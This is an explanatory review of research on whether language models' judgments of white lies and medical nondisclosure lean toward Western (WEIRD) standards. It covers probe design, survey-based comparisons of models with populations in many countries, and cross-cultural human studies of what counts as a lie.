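# Western-centric bias in language models' judgments of deception and disclosure

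## What would it mean for a model to judge lies by Western standards?

A large language model produces text in reply to a written prompt, using patterns it acquired from a very large body of writing. People can ask it moral questions, such as whether a friend lied or a doctor acted wrongly. To say that a model "judges" a lie means only that it outputs a verdict, without implying that it holds a view. Societies answer moral questions differently, and a model's answers may resemble those of some societies more than others. *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, found that on general questions of value, the answers of OpenAI's GPT were closest to those of people in Western countries. This result may or may not apply to the narrower subject of lying.

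WEIRD populations are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used the term in *The weirdest people in the world?* to criticize sampling in psychology. In the top journals of six branches of the field between 2003 and 2007, 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. Many were psychology undergraduates. A narrow sample does little harm if people everywhere respond in much the same way, or if the sample falls near the middle of the human range. But when Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative studies on topics including perception, fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning, they found substantial variation, with WEIRD groups frequently at the far end of it. They still expected people to have a good deal in common, but argued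 that samples like these could not show what it was.

A "Western standard" for lying here means a pattern in a population's answers, which someone has to measure. It differs from what Western philosophers say about lying and from what Western hospitals tell their doctors to do, although a model may have learned all three from its training text.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

Two cases recur throughout. In the gift case, a host gives his guest a scarf. She finds it ugly, but when he asks whether she likes it, she praises it. In the grandmother case, a doctor finds that an elderly woman has stomach cancer, and her family asks the doctor not to tell her.

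The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out a traditional definition with four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it true. The statement need not be false. Under this definition, the guest lies if she says "I love it" intending the host to believe her, and so does the doctor who says "it is only an ulcer".

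A white lie is told to spare or benefit the hearer, but the traditional definition still counts it as a lie because the speaker believes it false and aims to deceive. The encyclopedia's examples come close to both cases. In one, a husband tells his wife that an ugly new dress looks good on her. In the other, people at a deathbed say whatever will let the dying person go in peace. The linguist Eve Sweetser, whom the entry quotes on the deathbed example, also thought that a lie with major informational consequences is not "white", however justified. By that standard, "only an ulcer" may be too weighty to count as a white lie.

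Convention also complicates the gift case. When a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", and both understand this to mean that she does not wish to see him, the servant deceives nobody. The encyclopedia calls this a polite untruth and treats it as a kind of code. "I love it" may work the same way if everyone present knows that guests always praise gifts, but whether they all know this depends on where they are.

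Speakers can also mislead through a deceptive implicature, a literally true statement that leads the hearer to infer something false. *Lying Without Saying Something False?* (Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Dennis, who plans to go to a party after work and doesn't want his annoying friend Rebecca to come. When she asks whether he is going, he says "I have to work", which is true but leads her to conclude that he is not. The guest could mislead in the same way by saying "green has always been my colour", and the doctor by saying "your stomach is inflamed, and we are going to treat it".

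Most philosophers who write on the subject deny that deceptive implicatures are lies. Ordinary speakers' judgments are more mixed. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2021) gave four hundred participants fourteen deceptive implicatures, and the participants rated ten of them as lies. Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, tested a range of types and found only a couple that participants strongly rated as lies. These results evidently depend heavily on the choice of examples. A model that answers "misleading, but not a lie" therefore gives the majority answer among philosophers, which may not be the Western public's answer.

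The third possibility is withholding. The guest thanks her host and asks about his journey, and the doctor arranges treatment without giving a diagnosis. Neither has made a statement on the matter, so under the traditional definition neither has lied. Philosophers disagree about whether they have deceived anyone. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception to let someone continue without a true belief or with a false one. Others reply that leaving someone ignorant is not the same as leaving her mistaken. In the grandmother's case, much depends on what she already believes. If she has no idea what is wrong, the doctor's silence keeps her ignorant. If she has decided that it is an ulcer and the doctor does not correct her, the charge of deception is stronger.

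In medicine, nondisclosure means withholding a diagnosis or prognosis from a patient, with or without a false statement. It ranges from a tactful silence to telling the patient it is "only an ulcer". Clinicians call it collusion when relatives and staff agree to keep a patient uninformed. *Communication with Relatives and Collusion in Palliative Care* describes collusion as common to Western and non-Western societies, so keeping silent about a diagnosis does not reliably indicate a non-Western outlook.

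### Three questions about each case

A classification judgment is about whether an act was a lie or some other kind of deception, and an acceptability judgment is about whether it was acceptable. A third question is what the guest or the doctor should do. People can combine answers to these questions in almost any way. Someone may think that the guest lied and was right to do so. Someone else may deny that the doctor's silence is deception and still think it wrong, or think it permissible and still advise against it.

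Groups can differ even on which statements count as lies. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2001), in *Chinese and Canadian Adults’ Categorization and Evaluation of Lie- and Truth-Telling*, asked about false statements people make to conceal their own good deeds. Canadian adults classed these statements as lies, but Chinese adults did not. Weissman and Terkourafi cite two other examples from earlier research. In one, Spanish speakers in eastern Ecuador regarded something as polite and not a lie, while English speakers regarded it as a deceptive lie. In the other, Mopan Maya participants counted a false statement made by accident as a lie, while American participants did not.

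In other studies, people from different cultures largely agree on what counts as a lie. Reins and colleagues had reason to expect a difference between Russian and British participants, since earlier work had linked collectivist attitudes to greater tolerance of deception that keeps the peace, but the two groups' lie ratings were strongly similar. *Are the Concepts of Truth and Lying Shared Across Cultures?*, a study of 3,660 people in ten countries from Chile to China, also reports highly similar patterns for deceptive implicatures. People who agree that something is a lie can still disagree about whether it is acceptable. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* states that children reliably distinguish lies from truths by the age of four, while how harshly people judge a given lie depends partly on the conventions around them.

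What to do is a separate question, because real choices are seldom just "tell" or "don't tell". A clinical article, *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, advises doctors who face a request like the one from the grandmother's family to express respect for the family's values, explain that the team will not lie to the patient, and then ask the patient whether she wants the information herself or would rather her relatives received it. Someone who favours this course has not chosen between the family and the patient's right to know, since the patient may ask for her relatives to be told instead. In *I Do Not Believe We Should Disclose Everything to an Older Patient*, health professionals in Ethiopia described agreeing with the family of an eighty-year-old man not to tell him that he had COVID, and treating him anyway.

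Even the same group of doctors can handle disclosure differently depending on the patient's age. In *Cancer physicians’ attitude towards treatment of the elderly cancer patient*, a survey in a developed Asian country, 9% of the physicians would give a cancer diagnosis directly to an older patient, compared with 61% for a younger one. For the older patient, 54% would go to the family first, but none would tell only the family. A probe that offered only "disclose" and "conceal" as options would have missed most of what these doctors do.

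Reins and colleagues asked their participants separately whether each speaker had lied, whether the speaker had misled, and how they judged the act morally, because people who disapprove of a speaker may well say he lied if they have no other way to express it. Similarly, if a model is asked only one question and answers "she lied", the answer might reflect the meaning of the word or disapproval of what she did.

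### How a probe works

A probe is a fixed set of questions or short cases that researchers put to a model to measure a tendency in its answers. Small omissions in how a case is written can distort the results. Replying to Henrich and colleagues, Baumard and Sperber (2010) argued in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* that groups who play economic games differently may simply have understood the situation differently. In the grandmother case, one reader may picture a woman who has always left such things to her son, and another a woman who would be furious to learn what he had done. If the researcher does not specify which, two groups can give opposite verdicts even though they hold the same principle.

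The researcher then writes the prompt, which contains the case, the question and the form the answer should take, such as yes or no, or a rating from 1 to 7. Because a model can return different answers to the same prompt, the researcher runs it many times and records the distribution of answers. Atari and colleagues gave GPT questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes, and collected 1,000 answers to each, roughly the size of a national sample. For a separate word-grouping task, they ran the prompt 1,100 times because early trials suggested that some runs would yield no usable answer.

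The researcher then needs a human baseline, meaning answers to the same or comparable questions from a described sample of people. Atari and colleagues had 94,278 respondents in 65 nations. No baseline of that size exists for the scarf and grandmother cases, and for the medical case it is unclear whom to ask. *Communication in cancer care*, which takes India as its example, reports that relatives often want the diagnosis kept from the patient, while most patients prefer to be told. Surveying relatives and surveying patients would therefore give different "Indian" baselines, and a model could match one but not the other.

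Last, the researcher computes how far the model's answers lie from each group's. One common measure is Euclidean distance. With *n* questions, where *m*ᵢ is the model's average answer to question *i* and *h*ᵢ the group's,

*d* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*ₙ − *h*ₙ)²].

Another measure is correlation, which captures whether the model and the group rank the items in a similar way. Correlation and distance can give different results. If a model rated every lie exactly two points more acceptable than a Dutch sample did, the correlation would be perfect but the distance would be large. Atari and colleagues used both kinds of measure. They also found GPT to be an outlier from all the human groups on some dimensions, so even the group nearest to a model may be far from it.

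A single story is also too little evidence for deciding which group a model's judgments most resemble. Reins and colleagues collect results from several countries for one often-used story, in which Mary conceals a date with her former boyfriend by saying, truthfully, that he has been ill. On a scale where 7 means a definite lie, participants' ratings of her statement averaged 4.84 in Ecuador, 4.12 in Spain, 3.48 in the United States, 3.22 in Indonesia and 3.19 in Saudi Arabia. The American average is closer to the Saudi one than to the Spanish one. A model that answered 3.3 would be nearest to Indonesia, but we would learn very little from this about whether its answers were Western.

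### Three claims of bias

"The model has a Western bias" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test. It can mean that the model's default verdict, the one it gives when nobody mentions a country, is closest to the answers of WEIRD respondents. It can mean that the model's verdicts stay the same where human groups' verdicts differ. Or it can mean that the model's verdicts do vary, but in the wrong direction.

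To test either of the last two claims, a researcher has to specify a country or culture in the prompt. One way is a country label, which briefly states where the user or a character comes from. Another is cultural prompting, which tells the model to answer for, or as a member of, a named culture. Some invented figures show how the claims differ. Suppose that 20% of people in a Western country A and 70% in a country B find it acceptable for the doctor to keep silent, and that three models answer "acceptable" in the following shares of runs.

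| | No country named | Country A named | Country B named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 25% | 22% | 68% |
| Model Q | 60% | 60% | 62% |
| Model R | 25% | 30% | 10% |

Model P's only fault is a Western default. When a user in country B mentions the country, the model's answer is close to the local one, but otherwise it is close to country A's. Model Q would pass a test for a Western default, since its figure of 60% is nearer to B's than to A's, but its verdict hardly changes with the country. Model R also has a Western default, and it becomes stricter about silence where people are more lenient.

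The change in a model's verdict between the two countries, divided by the change in the human verdict, shows whether the model tracks the human difference. A ratio near 1 means that it does, a ratio near 0 means that its verdict barely changes, and a negative ratio means that its verdict moves in the wrong direction. A ratio well above 1 would mean that the model exaggerates the difference. The ratio is 46/50, or 0.92, for Model P, 0.04 for Model Q and −0.4 for Model R.

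The ratio is only worth computing where the human groups differ. If lie ratings for deceptive implicatures are as similar across countries as the ten-country study reports, a model that gives the same answer for all ten is not making a mistake, but one that changes its answer with each country label might be.

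## Do models' moral judgments in general resemble those of Western populations?

The claim examined here comes from Atari and colleagues, who gave GPT the questions of the World Values Survey. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which tabulates studies based on the survey, lists the version as GPT-3.5. After cleaning the data, Atari and colleagues used 262 variables, on subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics, to group GPT with the nations whose answers were most similar. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and next to a group of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

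They computed their headline correlation of −0.70 in two steps. For each nation, they first correlated GPT's answers with the national averages across all the variables to score how closely GPT resembled that nation. They then compared these scores with a published measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. The farther a nation was from the United States, the less GPT resembled it. The correlation does not measure how closely GPT agrees with Americans. The resemblance scores tracked wealth and development at least as closely as cultural distance, correlating at 0.85 with both income per head and the United Nations' index of human development. They also correlated at 0.69 with the share of the population online.

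The result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. All 49 scores depend on the same set of GPT answers, and culturally close countries tend to answer alike. A model with arbitrary answers would still resemble some region more than others, and the resemblance would fade with cultural distance from that region. Atari and colleagues adjusted for geographical clustering, but only results from other models can show whether GPT resembled Western populations by accident.

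When the researchers reduced the survey to its main dimensions of variation, GPT was close to WEIRD countries on the first two, which captured 34.3% of the variation, but it was an outlier on the third and fourth. GPT also resembled WEIRD populations on a task unrelated to morals or politics. Given three words such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", it tended to pair the two that share a category (hair and beard), as WEIRD people do, rather than the two that are used together (hair and shampoo). Of 31 populations, it was closest to the Dutch, the Finns, the Swedes and the Irish. The resemblance may therefore extend beyond moral judgments, though pairing words has little to do with judging whether a lie is acceptable.

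### Later tests of the default answer

Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 of the survey's questions on social values. The prompt told the model to answer as an average person in an unnamed country. They took the probability the model assigned to each option, rather than sampling answers, and compared that distribution with those of 64 countries and territories. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other. For example, if a question has four options and the model's distribution would match a country's after 30% of it moved down by one option, the distance is 0.3, or 0.1 after dividing by 3, the largest distance possible with four options.

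Qi and colleagues also scored each country separately on the five parts of WEIRD. Higher scores on each part went with a better match (a smaller distance), but the parts overlap heavily, since rich countries also tend to be educated and industrialized. When they entered all five in one regression, only two still predicted a smaller distance. Wealth was the stronger predictor (standardized coefficient −0.47, p = 0.004), and being Western was barely significant (−0.32, p = 0.047).

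When the prompt named the country, the model did relatively well for two groups of countries. One contained English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America, and the other contained the major East Asian societies and Russia. Research on lying sometimes uses East Asian participants as its non-Western sample, as Fu and colleagues did when they compared Chinese and Canadian adults, so a model could look culturally balanced on such a comparison and still do badly for poorer countries.

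GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Qi and colleagues chose it because GPT-4 refused more questions and gave probabilities too extreme to compare easily with human distributions. Newer evidence is more limited but suggests a similar pattern. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), answers given as a "typical person" fell in the Catholic European zone of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their survey answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that personal advice from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 leaned individualist. No one seems to have repeated the full 65-nation analysis on a 2026 model.

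The survey's questions on abortion and euthanasia are the closest it comes to decisions made at a patient's bedside. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models were more permissive about abortion than the world average, and that all except Qwen, a Chinese model, were more favourable to euthanasia. This would be consistent with a leaning towards Western views, but models that were simply more permissive could differ from the world average in the same way.

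The default may also depend on the language of the question. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models a 36-item questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages. The questionnaire measures how much weight a respondent gives to care, equality, proportionality (reward according to contribution), loyalty, authority and purity. The models, all since superseded, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and small versions of Llama and Mistral. For six of the languages, Aksoy compared their scores with those of 100 human respondents per language. The models' scores were most consistent and closest to people's in English, and further from people's in Arabic and Japanese. Pooled across languages, GPT-4o mini's scores for loyalty and authority did not differ significantly from people's, but its score for care differed sharply.

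Aksoy concludes that the models do not simply carry English morality into other languages, because their scores change with the language. But the evidence is ambiguous, because the differences between English and the other languages were mostly small, except with Spanish, and we would also expect small differences if the models did carry English norms across.

### Predicting what people elsewhere think

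A different kind of study asks the model about named countries. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, took 19 behaviours that World Values Survey respondents in 55 countries had rated from never to always justifiable. They added eight moral questions from a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, in 39 countries. For most models, they compared the probabilities of two sentences that differ only in a moral term, such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" and "In Egypt, divorce is never justifiable". The score is

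Δ = log *p*(moral sentence) − log *p*(non-moral sentence),

averaged over five pairs of moral terms and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. OpenAI's interface did not give them the probabilities they needed for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so they asked those models for a number on the same scale. Correlations with the World Values Survey ran from 0.543 for GPT-3.5 down to −0.408 for a small Qwen model. Size was no guarantee of a good match, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored −0.329.

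In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) found far higher correlations using 20 models released between 2020 and 2025. They prompted each model to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason step by step about whether the behaviour is acceptable in that culture, and then give a score. Claude 3 Opus's scores, averaged over five runs, had a correlation of 0.903 with the World Values Survey. The table gives the correlations for three of the models that appear in both studies.

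| Model | *Exploring Cultural Variations* | *EvalMORAAL* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.504 (direct rating) | 0.890 (rating after reasoning) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.472 (direct rating) | 0.837 (rating after reasoning) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.036 (sentence probabilities) | 0.661 (sentence probabilities) |

The reasoning step may explain the improvement for the two OpenAI models, but it cannot explain the result for Llama, because both studies tested Llama using sentence probabilities, with nearly the same sentences. The studies also treat missing answers differently. *Exploring Cultural Variations* enters them as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes a country with many non-answers look stricter than it is. *EvalMORAAL* enters them at the midpoint, which makes the same country look more neutral. I would not put much weight on either study's exact figures.

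A high correlation is also easier to achieve than it may seem. People almost everywhere find divorce easier to justify than theft, so a model that gave each behaviour its world average rating, regardless of country, would still correlate positively with the survey.

The regional pattern in *EvalMORAAL* is more informative. Averaged over the 20 models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones, with the weakest results in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Part of this gap could be statistical, because if a country's respondents condemn nearly everything on the list, their answers leave little variation for a model to match. The gap also concerns how well models can predict opinion rather than how they judge by default, so a model that predicts Pakistani opinion well may still answer like an American when the prompt doesn't mention Pakistan.

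None of the 23 behaviours in the two surveys involves lying to spare someone's feelings or telling a patient the truth. The closest are forms of cheating for personal gain, such as tax evasion, fare-dodging and claiming benefits without entitlement. The questionnaire Aksoy used has no scale for honesty either. Any conclusion about the scarf or the grandmother drawn from these studies is therefore an inference from a related task.

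### Flattened differences between countries

A model may also give nearly the same answer for every country on questions where the countries disagree, as the invented Model Q did. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the score for each behaviour varied between countries. The variance averaged 0.075 in the World Values Survey, but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the five models tested. On homosexuality, one of the behaviours that divide countries most, the variance was 0.209 in the survey and 0.002 in BLOOM, a multilingual model. The models also rated the behaviours as more acceptable than survey respondents did, with averages between 0.104 and 0.474 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.576 for the survey.

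These were versions of GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Qwen with fewer than a billion parameters, tiny by present standards. The researchers also had to scale sentence probabilities to compare them with ratings, so the apparent size of the flattening depends partly on how they did this. Two other results in the study avoid the scaling problem. None of the correlations between model variance and survey variance was significant, so the models did not reliably vary more on the behaviours that divide countries more. When the prompt asked whether people in two countries judged a behaviour similarly, the models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

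Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found that larger models flattened cultural differences in a more open-ended task. They took summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, machine-translated each into 14 languages, and collected 588 short statements of the story's moral from readers in the matching countries. They told the models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote morals close in meaning to the readers', and human judges preferred the models' morals. But the models' morals varied much less from language to language than the readers' did and drew on a narrower set of values.

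The human differences in that study were small. Morals from readers of different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and morals from readers of the same language were only 0.011 more similar (p = 0.054). Wu and Piper had also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output. This could exaggerate the contrast with the models, although they report that restoring the discarded morals did not undermine the results. Interpreting a story is quite different from judging a lie, but this study is still better evidence about capable models than anything from GPT-2.

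Models also flatten differences within countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* reports that model answers cluster far more tightly than the answers of a real population. For example, if 70% of people in a country would accept the doctor's silence towards the grandmother, a model that always answered "acceptable" would match the majority but fail to represent the other 30%.

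### Do the models resemble any human group?

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*, doubt that "Western" is the right description. They find that a model's answers to any one question vary little and cover a small part of the range of human opinion, but which part they cover changes at random from one question to the next. A model might resemble young graduates on divorce and elderly villagers on taxes. They contrast this with two existing positions, that models can represent human respondents and that models reproduce the views of particular social groups. On their account, a model appears closest to a particular country only because many unrelated errors have been averaged together.

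Some of the apparent resemblance may come from the format of the questionnaire. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* put questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. The answers were determined by the order and labels of the options, and models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers shuffled the options, the answers moved towards an even spread, regardless of the model's size or training data. A model that answers at random would still resemble some human groups more than others. If one population splits 50–50 on a question and another splits 90–10, the model's answers will be closer to the first population's, although it shares no opinion with either.

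Models that carry information about opinion can still be a poor match for everyone. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey and found that small or skewed samples of people came closer to the population's averages than the models did. Some subgroups of 3 to 42 people were significantly more accurate.

Boelaert and colleagues and Atari and colleagues could both be partly right. A model's errors can vary in direction from question to question while its answers are still closer, on average, to those of rich Western countries. GPT's outlying position on two dimensions is consistent with this. But if the errors were entirely random, different models and sets of questions should not repeatedly produce answers resembling those from the same part of the world. Qi and colleagues got results similar to those of Atari and colleagues, which is evidence against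 pure randomness, but it is weakened because both tested versions of GPT-3.5. The 2026 findings on typical-person answers and on advice are stronger evidence because they come from separate tests and, for the advice, from three developers' models.

The disagreement affects how we should expect models to judge the scarf and the grandmother. If a model leans Western consistently across topics, we can expect the same lean in its judgments of lying. But if the bias varies by topic, a Western average over 262 variables gives us no reason to predict a Western verdict on white lies. To find out which is true, we have to ask models about lying directly.

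### Where a Western lean might come from

The most common explanation is the training text. Atari and colleagues point out that almost half the world's population had no internet access in 2023 and that English dominates the text available to developers. They think this is the most likely cause, which they summarize as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", but they did not test it.

Qi and colleagues partly tested whether the model matches rich countries better because those countries supply more of its training text. If so, the amount of text from each country should account for the link between wealth and match. Developers seldom publish such figures, so the researchers used three substitutes. The number of internet users in a country was unrelated to how well the model matched it, and the share of the population online did not explain the link. A rating of internet freedom, which covers obstacles to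 access, censorship and violations of users' rights, explained some of it, but most of the effect of wealth and of being Western remained. The group of East Asian societies and Russia that the model also matched well did not have especially free internet. These results don't rule out training text as the explanation, because a country's internet conditions only roughly indicate how much of its writing ends up in a model.

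Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues found no convincing advantage for multilingual models over English-only ones. This is only weak evidence against the idea that English training text is the problem, because the models they compared were small.

Another possible cause is the people who rate models' outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with American public opinion. It found that models trained this way gave answers more like those of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and less like those of the population as a whole. So feedback may push a model towards the "educated" and "rich" parts of WEIRD, at least within the United States. The study covers models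 from 2023 or earlier, and it does not separate the raters' influence from that of the instructions developers give them. Qi and colleagues could not test the raters' influence because developers disclose little about them. They add that internet freedom might partly reflect where the raters live, in which case their evidence that training text contributes to the bias would also be evidence that raters do.

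Feedback is one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Post-training also includes training the model to follow instructions. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which uses World Values Survey data, attributes a loss of cross-cultural variance to post-training and to further training on survey answers. In *Exploring Cultural Variations*, instruction-tuned models matched the survey better than other models did, but they also differed in size and training data, and the researchers could not separate these factors. The two findings are compatible, because post-training could make a model better at describing a country's norms when the prompt asks for them while narrowing the range of answers it gives.

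*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) takes another approach, testing whether models from three geopolitical origins favour their home countries. It uses a single survey question, chosen partly with the risk of refusals in mind, so it can show little about moral judgment in general. Models from different countries also differ in their training text, raters and instructions all at once. A cleaner test would take one model before post-training, train copies of it on ratings from people in different countries, and give every copy the same probe.

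## How much do people's judgments of white lies differ between cultures?

A model can only have a Western bias about the guest and her scarf if Western people judge her differently from other people. The available averages on whether a white lie is a lie differ modestly between cultures and do not divide the West from everyone else. Several studies do report cultural differences in whether a white lie is acceptable, though not always in the direction one would expect.

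### Is a white lie a lie?

Much of the cross-cultural research on the word "lie" uses a method that the linguists Coleman and Kay introduced in 1981. They proposed that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of elements present or absent, and asked Americans whether the character in each had lied. If people rate a true statement that the speaker believes is false as more of a lie than a false statement made by mistake, then belief matters more than falsity to their idea of a lie.

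One of the stories concerns a white lie. *Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha, 2020) presented Indonesian speakers with a version in which Sandi goes to dinner at his boss's house and nobody enjoys the evening. As he leaves, he tells the boss's wife that it was a terrific party. He wants to say something nice and doesn't expect her to believe him. His statement is false and he believes it false, but he does not intend to deceive.

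Participants answer whether the character in each story lied and how sure they are that other people would agree. The two answers give a score from 1 (not a lie, very sure) to 7 (a lie, very sure), with 4 for "can't say". An average is hard to interpret because very different answers can produce the same one. A group averages 5 if everyone answers "a lie, but not too sure", or if two-thirds answer "a lie, very sure" and the rest answer "not a lie, very sure".

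Adha (2023) brings together results from eight samples in *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*. The table gives the averages for the dinner story and two others. In the nurse story, a nurse confuses two patients' charts and tells the doctor that a man is due to have his appendix out, when he is due to have his tonsils out. In the ticket story, a man with a ticket for a match phones his boss to say he is sick, then discovers that he really is.

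| Sample | Dinner (white lie) | Nurse (honest mistake) | Ticket (excuse that turns out true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 5.93 | 4.75 | 5.16 |
| Madrid | 5.44 | 3.98 | 5.37 |
| Hungary | 5.37 | 2.47 | 3.45 |
| Indonesia | 5.25 | 4.59 | 1.63 |
| Russia | 4.96 | 3.48 | 3.28 |
| United States | 4.70 | 2.97 | 4.61 |
| China | 4.42 | 5.44 | 2.57 |
| Mecca | 4.31 | 1.94 | 4.27 |

All eight averages for the white lie are on the "lie" side of the midpoint. They span 1.62 points, compared with 3.50 for the nurse case and 3.74 for the ticket case. Groups that disagree about what makes something a lie can still agree about Sandi, because what he says is false and he believes it is false. The Western samples do not cluster, since the American average is closer to the Chinese and Meccan averages than to the Madrid average.

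Adha treats an average between 3.01 and 4.99 as a sign that respondents were uncertain, which would apply to half the samples here. The Russian average was 4.96, but the median and the most common score were both 6. This suggests that the typical Russian respondent was fairly sure the guest had lied, and that a minority who disagreed pulled the average down.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Researchers collected the data over about forty years, and the four newest samples (81 Chinese, 102 Indonesian, 110 Hungarian and 119 Russian respondents) came from online questionnaires that people could answer more than once. Adha acknowledges that the samples do not represent their countries and that the comparison needs proper statistical analysis. The method also excludes anyone who gives the "wrong" answer to two control stories, one an obvious lie and the other an obvious truth,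 which removed 18 of the 120 Indonesians. This filters out careless respondents, but it could also remove people with an unusual idea of lying, whose answers are relevant to a study of cultural differences.

### Different ideas of what makes a lie

Adha concludes that Indonesian and Chinese speakers rely mostly on whether a statement is false and hardly consider what the speaker believes, whereas belief matters most to Hungarians and Russians. The Indonesian scores fit this well, since Indonesians were more inclined to say that the mistaken nurse had lied than that the man with the ticket had. One Indonesian participant felt sorry for the man and thought he hadn't lied, because he really was ill.

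The Chinese scores are harder to interpret. In another story, a girl who hasn't studied for a maths test tells her mother she is sick, and turns out to have a fever. Her statement is true, yet the Chinese average was 5.45, almost the same as for the nurse. Adha suggests that Chinese respondents take a particularly negative view of children who deceive their parents. If so, the score reflects who was deceiving whom as well as what these respondents mean by a lie.

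The differences also do not split simply between Western and non-Western cultures. The Meccan sample ranked the three elements in the same order as the American one (belief, then intention, then falsity), and Ecuadorians gave the mistaken nurse a higher lie score than Indonesians did.

Translation is another difficulty. *Lying* (Erut, 2021) studied the concept of lying in eleven languages and found both similarities and differences. The speaker's intentions mattered in a wide range of communities, but Japanese and Korean have no simple way to distinguish lying from unknowingly saying something untrue. An earlier study using Coleman and Kay's stories found that falsity mattered most to Japanese speakers, which may partly reflect the words researchers have to use to ask the question.

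Erut also worked in Shuar-Achuar communities in Ecuador, where judgments about lying are connected to ideas about whether anyone can know the future. This could affect how people there judge a doctor who promises a recovery, but it is less relevant to a compliment about a scarf.

Sandi doesn't expect his hostess to believe him in the dinner story, whereas the guest with the scarf may well want her host to think she likes it. If she does, her "I love it" has all three elements of a typical lie. The story in which someone eats a cake and denies it also has all three, and its average rating was between 6.42 and 6.97 in all eight samples, but that person lies to protect himself. None of the eight stories combines a kind motive with an intention to deceive, so we cannot tell from them whether people everywhere would rate the guest's remark as high as the denial about the cake.

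Motive probably matters too. Cantarero and Szarota found in *When is a lie more of a lie?* that how far people label a deception a lie depends partly on how much they think it benefits others, and that their moral judgment of the act explains this connection. Two groups could therefore use the word "lie" in the same way but rate the dinner guest differently because one group thinks better of him.

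Adha considers a similar proposal by other researchers, that a statement seems less like a lie the more it benefits other people. The relatively low Chinese score for the dinner story fits this proposal, but the Indonesian score does not. Indonesians said that a lie could be a way of being polite, yet they gave the dinner compliment the second-highest lie score of the eight stories, after the cake denial.

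### Misleading without saying anything false

The guest could also avoid the issue by saying "green has always been my colour", which would be a deceptive implicature. The evidence of agreement between countries is stronger for this kind of statement. *Are the Concepts of Truth and Lying Shared Across Cultures?* found similar patterns of answers in ten countries, including Japan, Israel and South Africa as well as Western ones. Participants judged some literally true statements to be lies, or even to be false. But the study did not test white lies, so it does not show how people classify a guest who says outright that she loves the scarf.

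A comparison of Chinese and German participants, which Reins and colleagues review, also found considerable agreement. Both groups mostly judged a misleading suggestion to be a lie when it came from a particular word, such as "some" when the truth was "all", but not when it depended on the surrounding conversation. The researchers used different stories for the two types of suggestion, so another difference between the stories may explain the contrast.

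Reins and colleagues compared 300 people in the United Kingdom with 136 Russians in Moscow, mostly psychology students, and 97 Russians living mainly in Western countries. In one of their stories, Emma has bought a house with money she inherited from her mother. To hide this from an acquaintance, she shows her a photograph of herself with a giant lottery cheque. The Moscow group gave slightly lower lie ratings than the British group. The largest difference, for deceptions by action such as Emma's, was about a third of a standard deviation. The lie ratings of the Russians abroad did not differ significantly from those of the British.

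### Is a white lie acceptable?

The same participants also rated how morally good or bad each act was. Both Russian groups were significantly more lenient than the British, even though the Russians living abroad had classified the deceptions much as the British did.

The difference in moral judgments was small, and all the groups mostly thought the deceptions were bad. Both Russian groups also found the acts less misleading than the British did, so they may have been lenient partly because they saw less deception. Moreover, Emma wants to keep her own affairs private and is not trying to spare anyone's feelings. These results therefore don't show that Russians would be more lenient than the British about the scarf.

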